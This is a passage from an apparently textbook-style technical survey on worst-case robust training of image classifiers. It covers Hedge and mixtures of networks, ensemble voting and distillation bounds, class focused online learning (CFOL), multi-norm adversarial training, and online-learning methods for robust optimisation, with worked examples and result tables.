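Cross-entropy is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. It meets the condition because its second derivative, $1/p^2$, is positive. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class, their average loss is 1.20, but the loss of their average prediction is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69. Averaging lowers the loss more when the networks disagree more. In one of Chen and colleagues' digit experiments, a mixture of 50 networks had a worst-case cross-entropy of 1.31 with random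 draws and 0.34 with averaging.

Hedge requires bounded losses. Capping the loss at 1 meets this requirement but breaks the argument, because the capped loss is no longer convex. For example, if two networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, their average capped loss is 0.55, but the averaged prediction has a loss of 0.79. Dividing the loss by a constant preserves convexity.

Jensen's inequality applies to the networks' outputs, so it holds however those outputs depend on the parameters. Averaging the parameters instead can produce a different function. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$ and the result by $b$. The settings (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both produce $4x$, but their average is (0, 0), which produces zero for every input. Chen and colleagues' theorem covers averaged parameters only if the loss is convex in them, as it is for logistic regression.

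They describe the ensemble as a network with one extra layer. That layer combines the outputs of $T$ complete networks, so a prediction takes $T$ times as much computation as with one. The linear program from the previous section reduces the number of networks to at most $m$, and the guarantee still holds because Jensen's inequality also applies to weighted averages.

An intermediate option is to draw a few networks for each prediction and average their outputs. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) proves that when all members of an ensemble are expected in advance to perform equally well, adding members always lowers the expected loss if and only if the loss is convex. Networks drawn independently from the same mixture meet the requirement of equal expected performance.

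### Voting can turn a mediocre mixture into a useless classifier

The 0/1 error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, is not convex, so a majority vote can do worse than a network drawn at random. Suppose there are two classes, three corruptions and three networks, and each network is right on every image under a different corruption and wrong on every image under the other two. A network drawn uniformly at random is wrong with probability 2/3 under each corruption. A majority vote is always wrong, because two of the three networks are wrong under each corruption.

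Averaging probabilities can fail in the same way. If the correct class gets 0.9 from the network that is right and 0.2 from each of the other two, the average is 0.43 and the ensemble picks the wrong class. The ensemble's cross-entropy is 0.84, lower than the members' average of 1.11, but its error rate is 100%, compared with 67% for the members. The guarantee for averaged ensembles therefore applies to cross-entropy and limits the error rate only indirectly. A wrong answer requires the correct class to have a probability of at most 1/2, which means a cross-entropy of at least 0.69 on that example, so the error rate is at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.69.

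For majority votes there is a direct bound. If more than half the networks are right about an image, the vote is right. A wrong vote therefore means that at least half are wrong, and for every image

$$\mathbf 1[\text{vote wrong}]\ \le\ 2\times(\text{share of networks that are wrong}).$$

Averaging over the images shows that the vote's error rate under each corruption is at most twice the members' average. No smaller factor works in general. If 51 of 101 networks are wrong on the same 10% of images and all are right on the rest, the members' average error is 5.05% and the vote's is 10%.

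*Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar bound for an attacker who picks from a finite list of perturbations separately for each image. The vote's robust error is at most twice that of the best single classifier in the class, plus a small error term. The paper attributes the factor of two to the need for one classifier to be right on all the perturbations at once. The earlier guarantee for random draws doesn't have this factor, but it assumes the attacker chooses the perturbation before the draw.

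Voting works well when the networks make mistakes on different images, and does badly only when their mistakes coincide. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) uses the best case, where on each training example fewer than half the classifiers are wrong, so the majority vote makes no training errors.

In *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024) prove that, under a standard assumption about randomised computation, no efficient method can always find a deterministic rule that matches the random draw's error rate. This holds even if ordinary training is efficient. Their proof uses data distributions that give the same input different labels. A coin flip is right half the time whichever label applies. To match that, a deterministic rule has to balance its answers across many overlapping groups of inputs, which is an NP-hard problem.

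The difficulty goes away if an input's label follows the same distribution wherever the input appears. Many image corruptions should come close to meeting this condition, although a rotated 6 can look like a 9. When it holds, Larsen and colleagues randomly draw a network for each possible input and always use that network's answer for that input, taking extra care with inputs common enough to skew the averages. The resulting classifier is deterministic but still needs all the stored networks.

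Drawing one network for the whole deployment is much riskier than drawing a new one for each prediction. In another example from Larsen and colleagues, each of $k$ classifiers is always wrong on a different one of $k$ distributions and always right on the others. Drawing a new classifier for each prediction gives an error rate of $1/k$ on every distribution, but keeping a single classifier gives an error rate of 1 on one of them.

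| Method | Networks run per prediction | Bound on cross-entropy | Bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random draw | 1 | Equal to the members' average | Equal to the members' average |
| Averaged ensemble | All | At most the members' average | Cross-entropy divided by 0.69 |
| Majority vote | All | Does not apply | Twice the members' average |
| Distilled network | 1 | None in advance | None in advance |

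### Distilling the mixture into one network

Distillation trains a single network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of one or more teachers. With several teachers, the usual target is their average prediction, and the training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the student has the original architecture, it is a proper solution and takes no more compute to run than one member of the mixture.

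The mixture's guarantee carries over to the student only if the student matches the ensemble closely under every corruption. If the student's cross-entropy exceeds the ensemble's by at most $\delta$ under each one, its worst-case loss is at most $\delta$ higher than the ensemble's. But ordinary distillation minimises an average loss, and an average excess of 0.1 over four equally common corruptions could be 0.4 under one and zero under the others. Running Hedge on the distillation losses would control the worst case, but its output would again be a mixture, this time of students.

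In *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou (2024) measured this kind of loss with groups of images instead of corruptions. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can do well on average by relying on the background and still fail on the unusual combinations. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, hair colour is similarly correlated with gender. They retrained each teacher's last layer on data with equal numbers from each group, then distilled ten teachers into one student. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs.

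| Classifier | Waterbirds, all images | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, all images | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large teacher | 94.2 | 90.9 | 93.7 | 90.1 |
| Vote of small networks, retrained the same way | 93.5 | 90.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| One small network, retrained the same way | 91.4 | 86.7 | 92.3 | 88.9 |
| Small student of ten teachers | 90.8 | 82.9 | 92.4 | 83.4 |
| Large student of ten teachers | 92.8 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 88.3 |

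On CelebA, the small student matched the vote's overall accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was seven points lower. It was also lower than that of a small network whose own last layer was retrained. The large student lost little, which suggests that the small one lacked capacity. Kenfack and colleagues recovered much of the loss by giving more weight to teachers whose training signal differed most from that of a biased model. This raised the small student's worst-group accuracy to 87.9% and 91.9%.

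Robustness to small adversarial changes may not survive distillation either. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) compared two robust teachers using five distillation methods. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, one teacher's students averaged 40.7% robust accuracy and the other's averaged 50.6%. Across a wider collection of teachers, the more robust ones tended to have less robust students. Lee and Chung attribute this to training images that a small student cannot learn to classify robustly. The student is pushed to memorise noise when the teacher is confident about these images, but not when the teacher is uncertain.

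These teachers were single networks, but the explanation suggests that ensembles would make better teachers, because averaging predictions makes them less confident where the members disagree. Consistent with this, *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) reports that four similar teachers usually produced a more robust student than one did, although the ensemble did not seem more robust than its members. However, *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) notes that a single small student has trouble reproducing an ensemble's uncertainty, and favours using an ensemble of students.

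Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *MMT-ARD*, give a bound for students of several teachers. Define a network's margin as its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. For any change to the image of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$,

$$\text{student's margin}\ \ge\ \text{teachers' average margin}-2\Delta-2L\varepsilon .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest gap between the student's and the ensemble's scores on the unaltered image, and $L$ limits how fast any of the student's scores can change with the input. With an average margin of 4, $\Delta=0.5$, $L=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the bound is −2, which guarantees nothing. The bound also uses the teachers' margins on the unaltered image, so it does not depend on their robustness. Any protection comes from the student's own smoothness, and matching the teachers' predictions does not ensure that the student is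 smooth.

For a short list of corruptions, the trainer can at least measure the student's loss under each one on held-out images and reject the student if any loss is too high. An ensemble that needs less computation may then be the better choice. Jung and Song (2025), in *Two Is Better than One*, build one by pruning a single network in several ways and running only as many of the pruned versions as each prediction needs. They report inference up to 1.86 times faster, with better robustness than existing methods that combine pruning with adversarial training.

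## How is the method implemented for neural networks, and what did it achieve?

Chen and colleagues first tested their reduction on MNIST, small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained on 55,000 images and kept 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units, which is tiny by current standards. Each oracle call took 500 gradient steps on batches of 100 images, slightly less than one pass through the training set, and a run of $T=50$ rounds made 50 calls.

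They repeated the experiment with four lists of corruptions. Every list has four entries, one of which leaves the image unchanged. The other three are:

- Background set: a light grey tint, a gradient or a checkerboard behind the digit.
- Shrink set: a 25% reduction in width, in height or in both.
- Pixel set: random noise on every pixel, with values between −0.15 and −0.05, between −0.05 and 0.05, or between 0.05 and 0.15, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.
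- Mixed set: the checkerboard, the reduction in both directions, and the noise between −0.15 and −0.05.

### Hybrid and composite oracles

Chen and colleagues built the training oracle in two ways. The hybrid method is the sampling scheme described earlier, which draws one corruption for each training image. The composite method applies all four corruptions to every image in the batch, runs the same network on all four copies, and minimises the weighted sum of the losses:

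$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_t(i)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(c_i(x)),y\big),$$

where $c_i(x)$ is image $x$ after corruption $i$.

Both methods optimize the same weighted loss, but the hybrid method's gradients are noisier. If a corruption has a weight of 0.1, about ten images in a hybrid batch of 100 show it, and the number varies from batch to batch. The composite method applies the corruption to all 100 images and multiplies their loss by 0.1. It also processes four times as many images per step, and since both oracles ran for 500 steps, it used about four times as much computation.

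The experiment had three baselines. One trains every network on the same single corruption, and Chen and colleagues report the best of the four choices. Another cycles through the corruptions, one per round. The third runs the hybrid method with every weight fixed at 1/4. Only the third isolates the effect of the adversary, because the fixed weights are its only difference from the hybrid method.

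The table gives the cross-entropy under the worst corruption in each set after 50 rounds, averaged over ten runs. The last row is the loss of the averaged ensemble, and the other rows give the average loss of the individual networks.

| Method | Background | Shrink | Pixel | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single corruption | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Corruptions in turn | 28.35 | 11.54 | 1.93 | 9.92 |
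| Uniform weights | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Hybrid | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Composite | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Composite, averaged ensemble | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

Most of the improvement over the first two baselines comes from training each network on all the corruptions. A classifier that gave every digit a probability of 0.1 would have a loss of 2.30. The specialists have a higher loss than this on three of the four sets, which means they make very confident mistakes.

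Compared with uniform weights, the adversary in the hybrid method reduces the loss by 33% on the background set, 15% on the shrink set, 7% on the mixed set and less than 1% on the pixel set. The gain on the pixel set is too small to support Chen and colleagues' description of their results as far superior to all three baselines. The adversary has little to correct when the corruptions are about equally hard, which is probably the case in the pixel set, since even training on just one of them gives a loss of only 1.82.

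Averaging the predictions has a much larger effect than reweighting. One reason is that a few confident mistakes can dominate a network's average cross-entropy. A network has a loss of 23 on an image if it gives the correct digit a probability of $10^{-10}$. In an ensemble of 50, the average probability of the correct digit is at least 1/50 of the highest member's, so the ensemble's loss on an image can exceed the best member's by at most $\ln 50$, or 3.9. Chen and colleagues report ensemble losses only for the composite method, so an ensemble trained with uniform weights might have done nearly as well. They also give no error rates.

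Because the individual losses exceed 1, these results are evidence that the algorithm works in practice but don't test the bound.

### Larger steps and stable weights

For four corruptions and 50 rounds, Chen and colleagues' formula gives the adversary a step size of about 0.12. They also tried about 0.56, which produced lower losses. They tested no other values, but 0.56 is close to 0.47, the step size derived from the sharper regret bound.

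They attribute the improvement to how the weights change over the rounds. With both oracles, both step sizes and all four sets, the weights changed quickly at first and then settled, and independent runs settled on the same distribution. A larger step size reaches this distribution sooner, so fewer of the 50 networks come from the early rounds, when the weights were still far from it. The settling of the weights also explains why extra rounds brought diminishing returns.

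The regret bound doesn't guarantee that the weights converge. When they do, each later oracle call solves nearly the same training problem as the last, so training a new network every round seems wasteful.

### Training one network continuously

Implementations usually save computation by keeping a single network and repeatedly adjusting its weights slightly, one gradient step at a time. The whole game then takes about as much computation as one ordinary training run.

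The earlier proof does not cover this procedure, for two reasons. First, the proof needs each network to be a nearly best response to the weights of its round, and one gradient step after the weights change is usually not enough to achieve this. Changing the weights slowly gives the network more time to approach a best response, but for non-convex losses there is no general guarantee that it will. Second, the bound applies to the mixture of all the networks produced during training, but the trainer keeps only the last one.

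How well a single solution can replace the mixture depends on the problem. Chen and colleagues measured this in their other experiment, on choosing people to spread a message through a social network. In two tests on a graph of Wikipedia votes, the best single solution from the run achieved 99.5% and 85.5% of the mixture's worst-case reach. In a test on a small artificial graph, it achieved only 51%.

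### Class focused online learning

Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) tested the one-network scheme most thoroughly, in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*. Their starting point was that adversarial training protects some classes much better than others. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, standard adversarial training gave an average robust accuracy of 51.4%, but only 23.5% on the worst class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, robust accuracy on the worst class was zero.

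Their objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{y\in\{1,\dots,k\}}\ \frac{1}{|N_y|}\sum_{j\in N_y}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_j+\delta),y\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of classes and $N_y$ is the set of training images in class $y$. This combines the two kinds of attacker from the start of the subject. The attacker picks a separate perturbation for every image, and also picks one class on which to judge the network.

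Running Hedge over the classes would require the robust loss of every class at each step, and so a PGD attack on the whole training set. Pethick and colleagues instead use Exp3, an algorithm for adversarial bandit problems that Auer and colleagues published in 2002. It learns only from the class it has just sampled. Their method, class focused online learning (CFOL), repeats these steps:

1. Draw a class $y_t$ from the distribution $p_t$, and draw an image of that class at random.
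2. Attack the image with PGD and take a gradient step on the network's parameters.
3. If the network misclassified the attacked image, add $\eta/p_t(y_t)$ to the score of class $y_t$. Leave the other scores unchanged.
4. Turn the scores into a distribution $q_{t+1}$ by making each weight proportional to the exponential of the score, and set $p_{t+1}(y)=\gamma/k+(1-\gamma)\,q_{t+1}(y)$.

In practice, each step uses a batch of 128 images. The paper prints the score update with a minus sign, which would shift weight towards the easiest classes. The update needs a plus sign because the losses are the adversary's rewards in the paper's regret bound.

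Dividing by $p_t(y_t)$ corrects for uneven sampling. Suppose a class has an error rate of 0.6 and the algorithm samples it 5% of the time. Each error then counts as 20, so the expected contribution per step is $0.05\times0.6\times20=0.6$, the true error rate. Such estimates become very noisy when a probability is tiny, so the algorithm mixes in the uniform distribution to prevent this. With ten classes and $\gamma=1/2$, every class gets at least 5% of the samples and none gets more than 55%.

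The scores use the 0/1 error, which never exceeds 1, so the adversary avoids the range problem that cross-entropy causes. The network still trains on cross-entropy, so the two players optimise different quantities.

The adversary changes the class weights $q$ slowly. Pethick and colleagues set $\eta=2\times10^{-6}$, so one pass over the 50,000 images raises each class's score by about 0.1 times that class's error rate. If the network misclassifies 80% of attacked images in one class and 40% in another, each pass increases the first class's weight relative to the second's by about 4%.

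A variant samples the classes uniformly and multiplies each image's gradient by $k\,p_t(y)$, which leaves the expected update unchanged. The results were similar, with a worst-class robust accuracy of 31.0% on CIFAR-10. Pethick and colleagues note that this variant matches the update that Sagawa and colleagues used in 2019 for known groups of examples.

### What the CFOL guarantee covers

The theorem replaces the training oracle with a limit on mistakes. It assumes that the network makes at most $C$ errors in $T$ steps, whichever classes and images the adversary presents, with $C$ at least $k\ln k$. For $\gamma=1/2$ and $\eta=\sqrt{\ln k/(4kC)}$, let $\theta_{t_1},\dots,\theta_{t_n}$ be $n$ networks drawn at random from the training run, and let $L_y$ be the robust error rate on class $y$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

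$$\max_y \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n L_y(\theta_{t_j})\ \le\ \frac{6C}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{4k\Lambda}{T}}+\frac{(1+2k)\Lambda}{3T}+\sqrt{\frac{2\Lambda}{n}}+\frac{2\Lambda}{3n},$$

where $\Lambda=\ln(2k/\delta)$. The first term is six times the error rate during training. The next two come from sampling one image at a time and vanish as $T$ grows. The last two come from keeping only $n$ of the $T$ networks.

This bound guarantees nothing for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. If the network misclassifies about half the attacked images during training, the first term alone is about 3, and an error rate can't exceed 1. Much of the factor of six is slack, because the proof obtains $2C+4\sqrt{kC\ln k}$ and then rounds it up to $6C$. For a long run, the expression before rounding is close to $2C$, but that still gives a bound of about 1. The remaining factor of two appears because half the samples come from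 the uniform distribution, where the network may make few of its errors. A smaller $\gamma$ would bring this factor closer to one.

The bound also gives no useful guarantee for a single network. With ten classes and $\delta=0.05$, the fourth term is 3.5 when $n=1$, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,200 networks. Pethick and colleagues report from their experiments that one network is enough in practice.

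They also acknowledge that the $\eta$ that worked best was smaller than the theory suggests, and they take this as a sign that the limit on mistakes does not hold for every sequence of classes. As a rough estimate, two hundred passes over CIFAR-10 make about 10 million samples, and if half of them produce errors, the formula gives $\eta\approx10^{-4}$, about fifty times the value they used.

The theorem is more informative when errors eventually become rare. For linear classification with two classes, ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows with $C$ times the number of training examples. According to Pethick and colleagues, CFOL needs a number of steps that grows roughly with $C+k$ to control the worst class, because it stops spending time on classes the network already handles well.

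### How much CFOL helps the worst class

The main experiments used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and allowed changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. PGD took 7 steps in training and 20 in testing. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Average, standard | Average, CFOL | Worst class, standard | Worst class, CFOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.4 | 50.1 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
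| CIFAR-100 | 28.2 | 25.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| STL10 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 23.5 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Imagenette | 62.9 | 61.8 | 28.5 | 39.1 |

Robust accuracy on the worst class rose on every dataset. Average robust accuracy fell by about one point on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette and by about three points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have many more classes. It rose slightly on STL10. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images also rose, from 82.4% to 83.1% on average and from 63.3% to 68.3% for the worst class.

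Raising $\gamma$ reduces the loss in average accuracy. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, $\gamma=0.9$ gave 51.1% average accuracy and 27.2% worst-class accuracy, while $\gamma=0.5$ gave 50.1% and 30.8%. Worst-class accuracy varies a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about five points for CFOL at $\gamma=0.5$. Standard training had a mean worst-class accuracy of 20.7% over three runs, so CFOL's gain of roughly ten points at $\gamma=0.5$ is larger than this variation.

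Part of the gain in the table depends on when training stops. Pethick and colleagues normally kept the version of the network with the best average robust accuracy on held-out images. When they chose the version with the best worst-class accuracy instead, standard training reached 28.6% on its worst class and CFOL reached 32.6%. The gap between them shrank from 8.5 points to 4, and standard training's average fell to 49.1%, slightly below CFOL's 49.4%. Selecting the network by worst-class accuracy can thus provide about half the benefit without CFOL.

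The rest of the improvement seems to require weights that adapt during training. Pethick and colleagues trained a network, measured its robust accuracy on each class, and trained again with fixed weights that favoured the weak classes. Robust accuracy on the worst class stayed at 21.8% or 23.3%, depending on $\gamma$. Weighting individual images with the algorithm from *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* gave 23.7%. That algorithm learns 50,000 weights from about 200 visits to each image, whereas CFOL learns ten weights from millions of samples.

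All these figures are lower under AutoAttack, a stronger attack than PGD. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the worst class was 12.6% with standard training and 20.7% with CFOL, and average robust accuracy was 46.4% and 44.4%, respectively. The often-quoted rise from 23% to 32% was measured under PGD. CFOL keeps most of its advantage under AutoAttack, but the classifier still misclassifies about four out of five images in the worst class.

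### Defending against several types of attack

The adversary's options can also be types of attack. Most of this work uses three limits on the change to an image, each based on a different norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any coordinate, the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Under an $\ell_1$ limit of 12, an attacker can change twelve coordinates from 0 to 1, which exceeds an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 satisfies that $\ell_\infty$ limit, but the change has an $\ell_1$ norm of about 96, which exceeds the $\ell_1$ limit of 12.

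Training against one type of change leaves classifiers vulnerable to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports tests of ten models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. Their robust accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower in the worst case over several norms than in an $\ell_\infty$ test. Models trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes were consistently weakest against $\ell_1$ changes.

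Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define two simple remedies. "Max" runs every attack on each image and trains on the result with the highest loss, while "Avg" trains on all the results. Both multiply the computation needed to generate attacks by the number of attack types, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes for methods that combine separate PGD attacks. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) describes these two methods and a third that needs less computation because it picks one attack type at random each time.

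Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, put online weights between Max and Avg. If $F_i$ is the loss under attack type $i$, the adversary in their method chooses weights to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i F_i-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big\|w-\frac{\mathbf 1}{K}\Big\|_2^2 .$$

The second term penalizes unequal weights. Without it, all the weight would go to the attack with the highest loss, which, according to the paper, makes training unstable. With two attacks, losses of 1.0 and 0.6 and $\gamma=1$, the best weights are 0.7 and 0.3. At $\gamma=0.4$ or below, all the weight goes to the first attack, as in Max, while a very large $\gamma$ makes the weights nearly equal, as in Avg. Training alternates between one gradient step on the network and several gradient steps on both the perturbations and the attack weights.

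The experiments used MNIST with $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks and measured accuracy under the stronger of the two. Averaging gave 72.2% for a simple network and 84.3% for a convolutional one, while adaptive weights gave 73.4% and 84.8%. Adding a term that encourages the attacks to differ from each other reduced the advantage of adaptive weights to 0.2 percentage points or less. Training against only one attack gave between 66.3% and 84.1%, so most of the benefit came from including both. The paper describes convergence for this kind of problem as largely an open question.

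The same weighting helped attackers far more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations that would fool four MNIST classifiers at once, and succeeded on 48% of images with equal weights and 90% with adaptive weights. Two of the classifiers were much harder to fool than the others, and equal weighting put too little emphasis on them. This fits Chen and colleagues' experiment, where reweighting helped most when the options differed in difficulty.

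### Choosing among many attacks

Running every attack at every step becomes too slow when there are many attacks. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, used 21 types of attack, including the three norms and simulated snow, fog, blur and JPEG compression. Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), chooses one type per step. It favours attacks that have recently been useful to train on. It judges an attack's usefulness by how fast the loss under that attack is falling and how the losses under the other attacks changed after it was used. Rarely used attacks get a bonus so that the estimates of their usefulness don't go out of date.

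CAS gives more weight to an attack when training against it helps overall, whereas Hedge gives more weight to an attack that keeps causing high losses, even if training against it brings no improvement. Training with CAS is therefore not a zero-sum game and has no worst-case guarantee. The convergence proof for CAS assumes strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have.

The table gives the weighted average robust accuracy after fine-tuning adversarially trained networks, and the average time per run. Of these strategies, E-AT is the closest to Hedge because it samples the attacks with the lowest robust accuracy more often. PCGrad computes the gradients for all the attacks and removes the parts that conflict. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

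| Strategy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 51.4 | 27.5 | 55.9 | 2,387 |
| E-AT | 51.5 | 27.6 | 56.3 | 2,391 |
| Average of all attacks | 51.5 | 27.4 | 56.3 | 47,241 |
| PCGrad | 52.1 | 28.1 | 57.6 | 47,824 |
| CAS | 51.8 | 28.0 | 57.8 | 2,408 |

CAS performed nearly as well as PCGrad in a twentieth of the time. Its lead over random choice was only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, about one standard deviation across five runs, and 1.9 points on SVHN. Favouring the attacks that did the most damage barely changed the average. This is expected, because favouring them is meant to improve the worst case, which these averages do not measure.

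### Union accuracy

The usual worst-case measure is union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack type. Union accuracy allows for an attacker who can choose a different attack type for each image. Hedge-style weights over attack types protect only against a weaker attacker, who must choose one type for the whole dataset.

Published results suggest that the difference between the two is often negligible here. *S2O* (2026) compares several methods on CIFAR-10, including *RAMP* (2024), which trains the network to give similar predictions under different attack types. The smaller limits in the table are 2/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$, and the larger ones are 8/255 and 1.5, with an $\ell_1$ limit of 12 in both cases.

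| Method | Worst norm, smaller limits | Union, smaller limits | Worst norm, larger limits | Union, larger limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 55.4 | 55.4 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 56.4 | 56.4 | 35.7 | 35.6 |
| *RAMP* | 59.1 | 59.1 | 37.2 | 37.1 |
| RAMP with *S2O* | 59.9 | 59.9 | 37.6 | 37.5 |

In every row, union accuracy is within 0.1 points of accuracy under the worst single norm. Nearly all the images that fail under any attack also fail under the most damaging one, so choosing the attack type separately for each image barely helps the attacker. For these networks, an adversary with one weight per attack type would therefore optimize nearly the right objective.

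E-AT's low score at the larger limits is weak evidence against adaptive weights, because its original version trains only on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks and is weak against the $\ell_2$ attack at those limits.

The higher scores come from changes to the network's training or structure. S2O adds a penalty that reduces correlations between the network's parameters. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each input to a suitable combination of specialised subnetworks. It reports a union accuracy of 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. MSD, an earlier method for the same three norms, reached 15.2% and 35.8%.

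## What if the possible corruptions cannot be listed?

The adversaries in these experiments keep one weight for each entry in a short list, such as four corruptions, ten classes or 21 types of attack. Hedge cannot keep a weight for every possible pixel-wise change, because there are infinitely many.

A finite list can approximate some continuous sets of corruptions. Rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, in steps of one degree, make 61 options, and combining them with shifts of up to three pixels in each direction makes 2,989. The Hedge bound guarantees an error of at most 0.05 after about 6,400 oracle calls. If the network's loss changes little between neighbouring angles and positions, the guarantee also nearly holds for those in between.

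There are too many possible pixel-wise changes to list. Even if each of the 3,072 coordinates of a small colour image can only fall by $\epsilon$, stay the same or rise by $\epsilon$, there are $3^{3072}$, or about $10^{1466}$, possible changes to one image. The natural logarithm of this number is only about 3,375, so the Hedge bound gives about 2.7 million rounds. That many rounds is conceivable, but no computer can store or update a weight for every possible change. The adversary needs a way to pick a damaging change without going through the list.

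### Moving the noise by gradient steps

Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues (2014) proposed two ways to do this in *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning*. They studied general robust optimisation problems, where a decision $x$ must satisfy constraints $f_i(x,u_i)\le 0$, each convex in $x$, for every noise vector $u_i$ in an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$. Minimising a worst-case loss fits this form because one can test whether any decision keeps that loss below a given threshold, then use binary search to find the lowest achievable threshold.

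Adding noise often turns a problem into a harder type of problem. For example, a quadratic program with ellipsoidal noise becomes a semidefinite program, and Ben-Tal and colleagues report that the solvers of the time could handle quadratic programs a hundred to a thousand times larger than semidefinite ones. Their methods therefore call only a solver for the original problem, with the noise held fixed. The solver returns a decision that violates no constraint by more than $\epsilon$, or reports that no decision satisfies them all. It plays the same role as the training oracle for classifiers.

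The dual-subgradient method keeps one noise vector for each constraint and repeats two steps:

1. Move each noise vector a small step in the direction that raises $f_i$ at the latest decision, then project it back into $\mathcal U$.
2. Pass the noise vectors to the solver and store the decision $x^t$ that comes back.

The output is the average decision $\bar x$. Let $D$ be the diameter of $\mathcal U$ and $G$ an upper limit on the length of the gradient with respect to the noise. After $T=G^2D^2/\epsilon^2$ calls, the average violates no constraint by more than $2\epsilon$:

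$$\max_{u\in\mathcal U} f_i(\bar x,u)\ \le\ \max_{u\in\mathcal U}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f_i(x^t,u)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f_i(x^t,u_i^t)+\frac{GD}{\sqrt T}\ \le\ 2\epsilon .$$

The first inequality holds because $f_i$ is convex in the decision. The second is the regret bound for gradient steps, which requires $f_i$ to be concave in the noise and $\mathcal U$ to be convex. The third follows from the solver's guarantee and the choice of $T$. If the solver reports failure in any round, the robust problem has no solution either, because that round's noise is in $\mathcal U$.

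The number of variables does not appear directly in the bound. If a linear program's noise lies in a ball of radius 1 and has a total magnitude of 1, then 1,600 calls guarantee that no constraint is violated by more than 0.1.

Chen and colleagues give a version for infinite sets of losses in an appendix. The adversary picks a parameter $w$ from a convex set $\mathcal W$, and the loss $L(\theta,w)$ is concave in $w$ and changes no faster than $w$ does. In each round the adversary adds up the gradients of the past losses, multiplies the sum by a step size and projects the result onto $\mathcal W$. With a training oracle of factor $\alpha$, the mixture's expected loss under every $w$ is at most

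$$\alpha\tau+\max_{w\in\mathcal W}\|w\|_2\sqrt{\frac2T}.$$

As before, the loss need not be convex in $\theta$.

A list of $m$ corruptions is a special case, with $w$ as the vector of weights, but gradient steps are much less efficient than Hedge when the list is long. The gradient consists of $m$ losses between 0 and 1, so its norm can be as large as $\sqrt m$, and the error term grows to $\sqrt{2m/T}$. With 1,000 corruptions, getting the error term down to 0.05 takes 800,000 calls, compared with 5,527 for Hedge.

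Both theorems assume that the loss is concave in the noise, but this fails for pixel changes even with simple classifiers such as logistic regression, where the loss is convex in the change to the input. Gradient steps can then stop at a local maximum that is not the global one. Suppose the noise is a number between −1 and 1, and every network's loss falls from 0.5 at −1 to 0 at 0, then rises to 1 at +1. An adversary that starts below 0 moves to −1 and stays there, and its regret then grows by 0.5 every round.

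### Follow the perturbed leader

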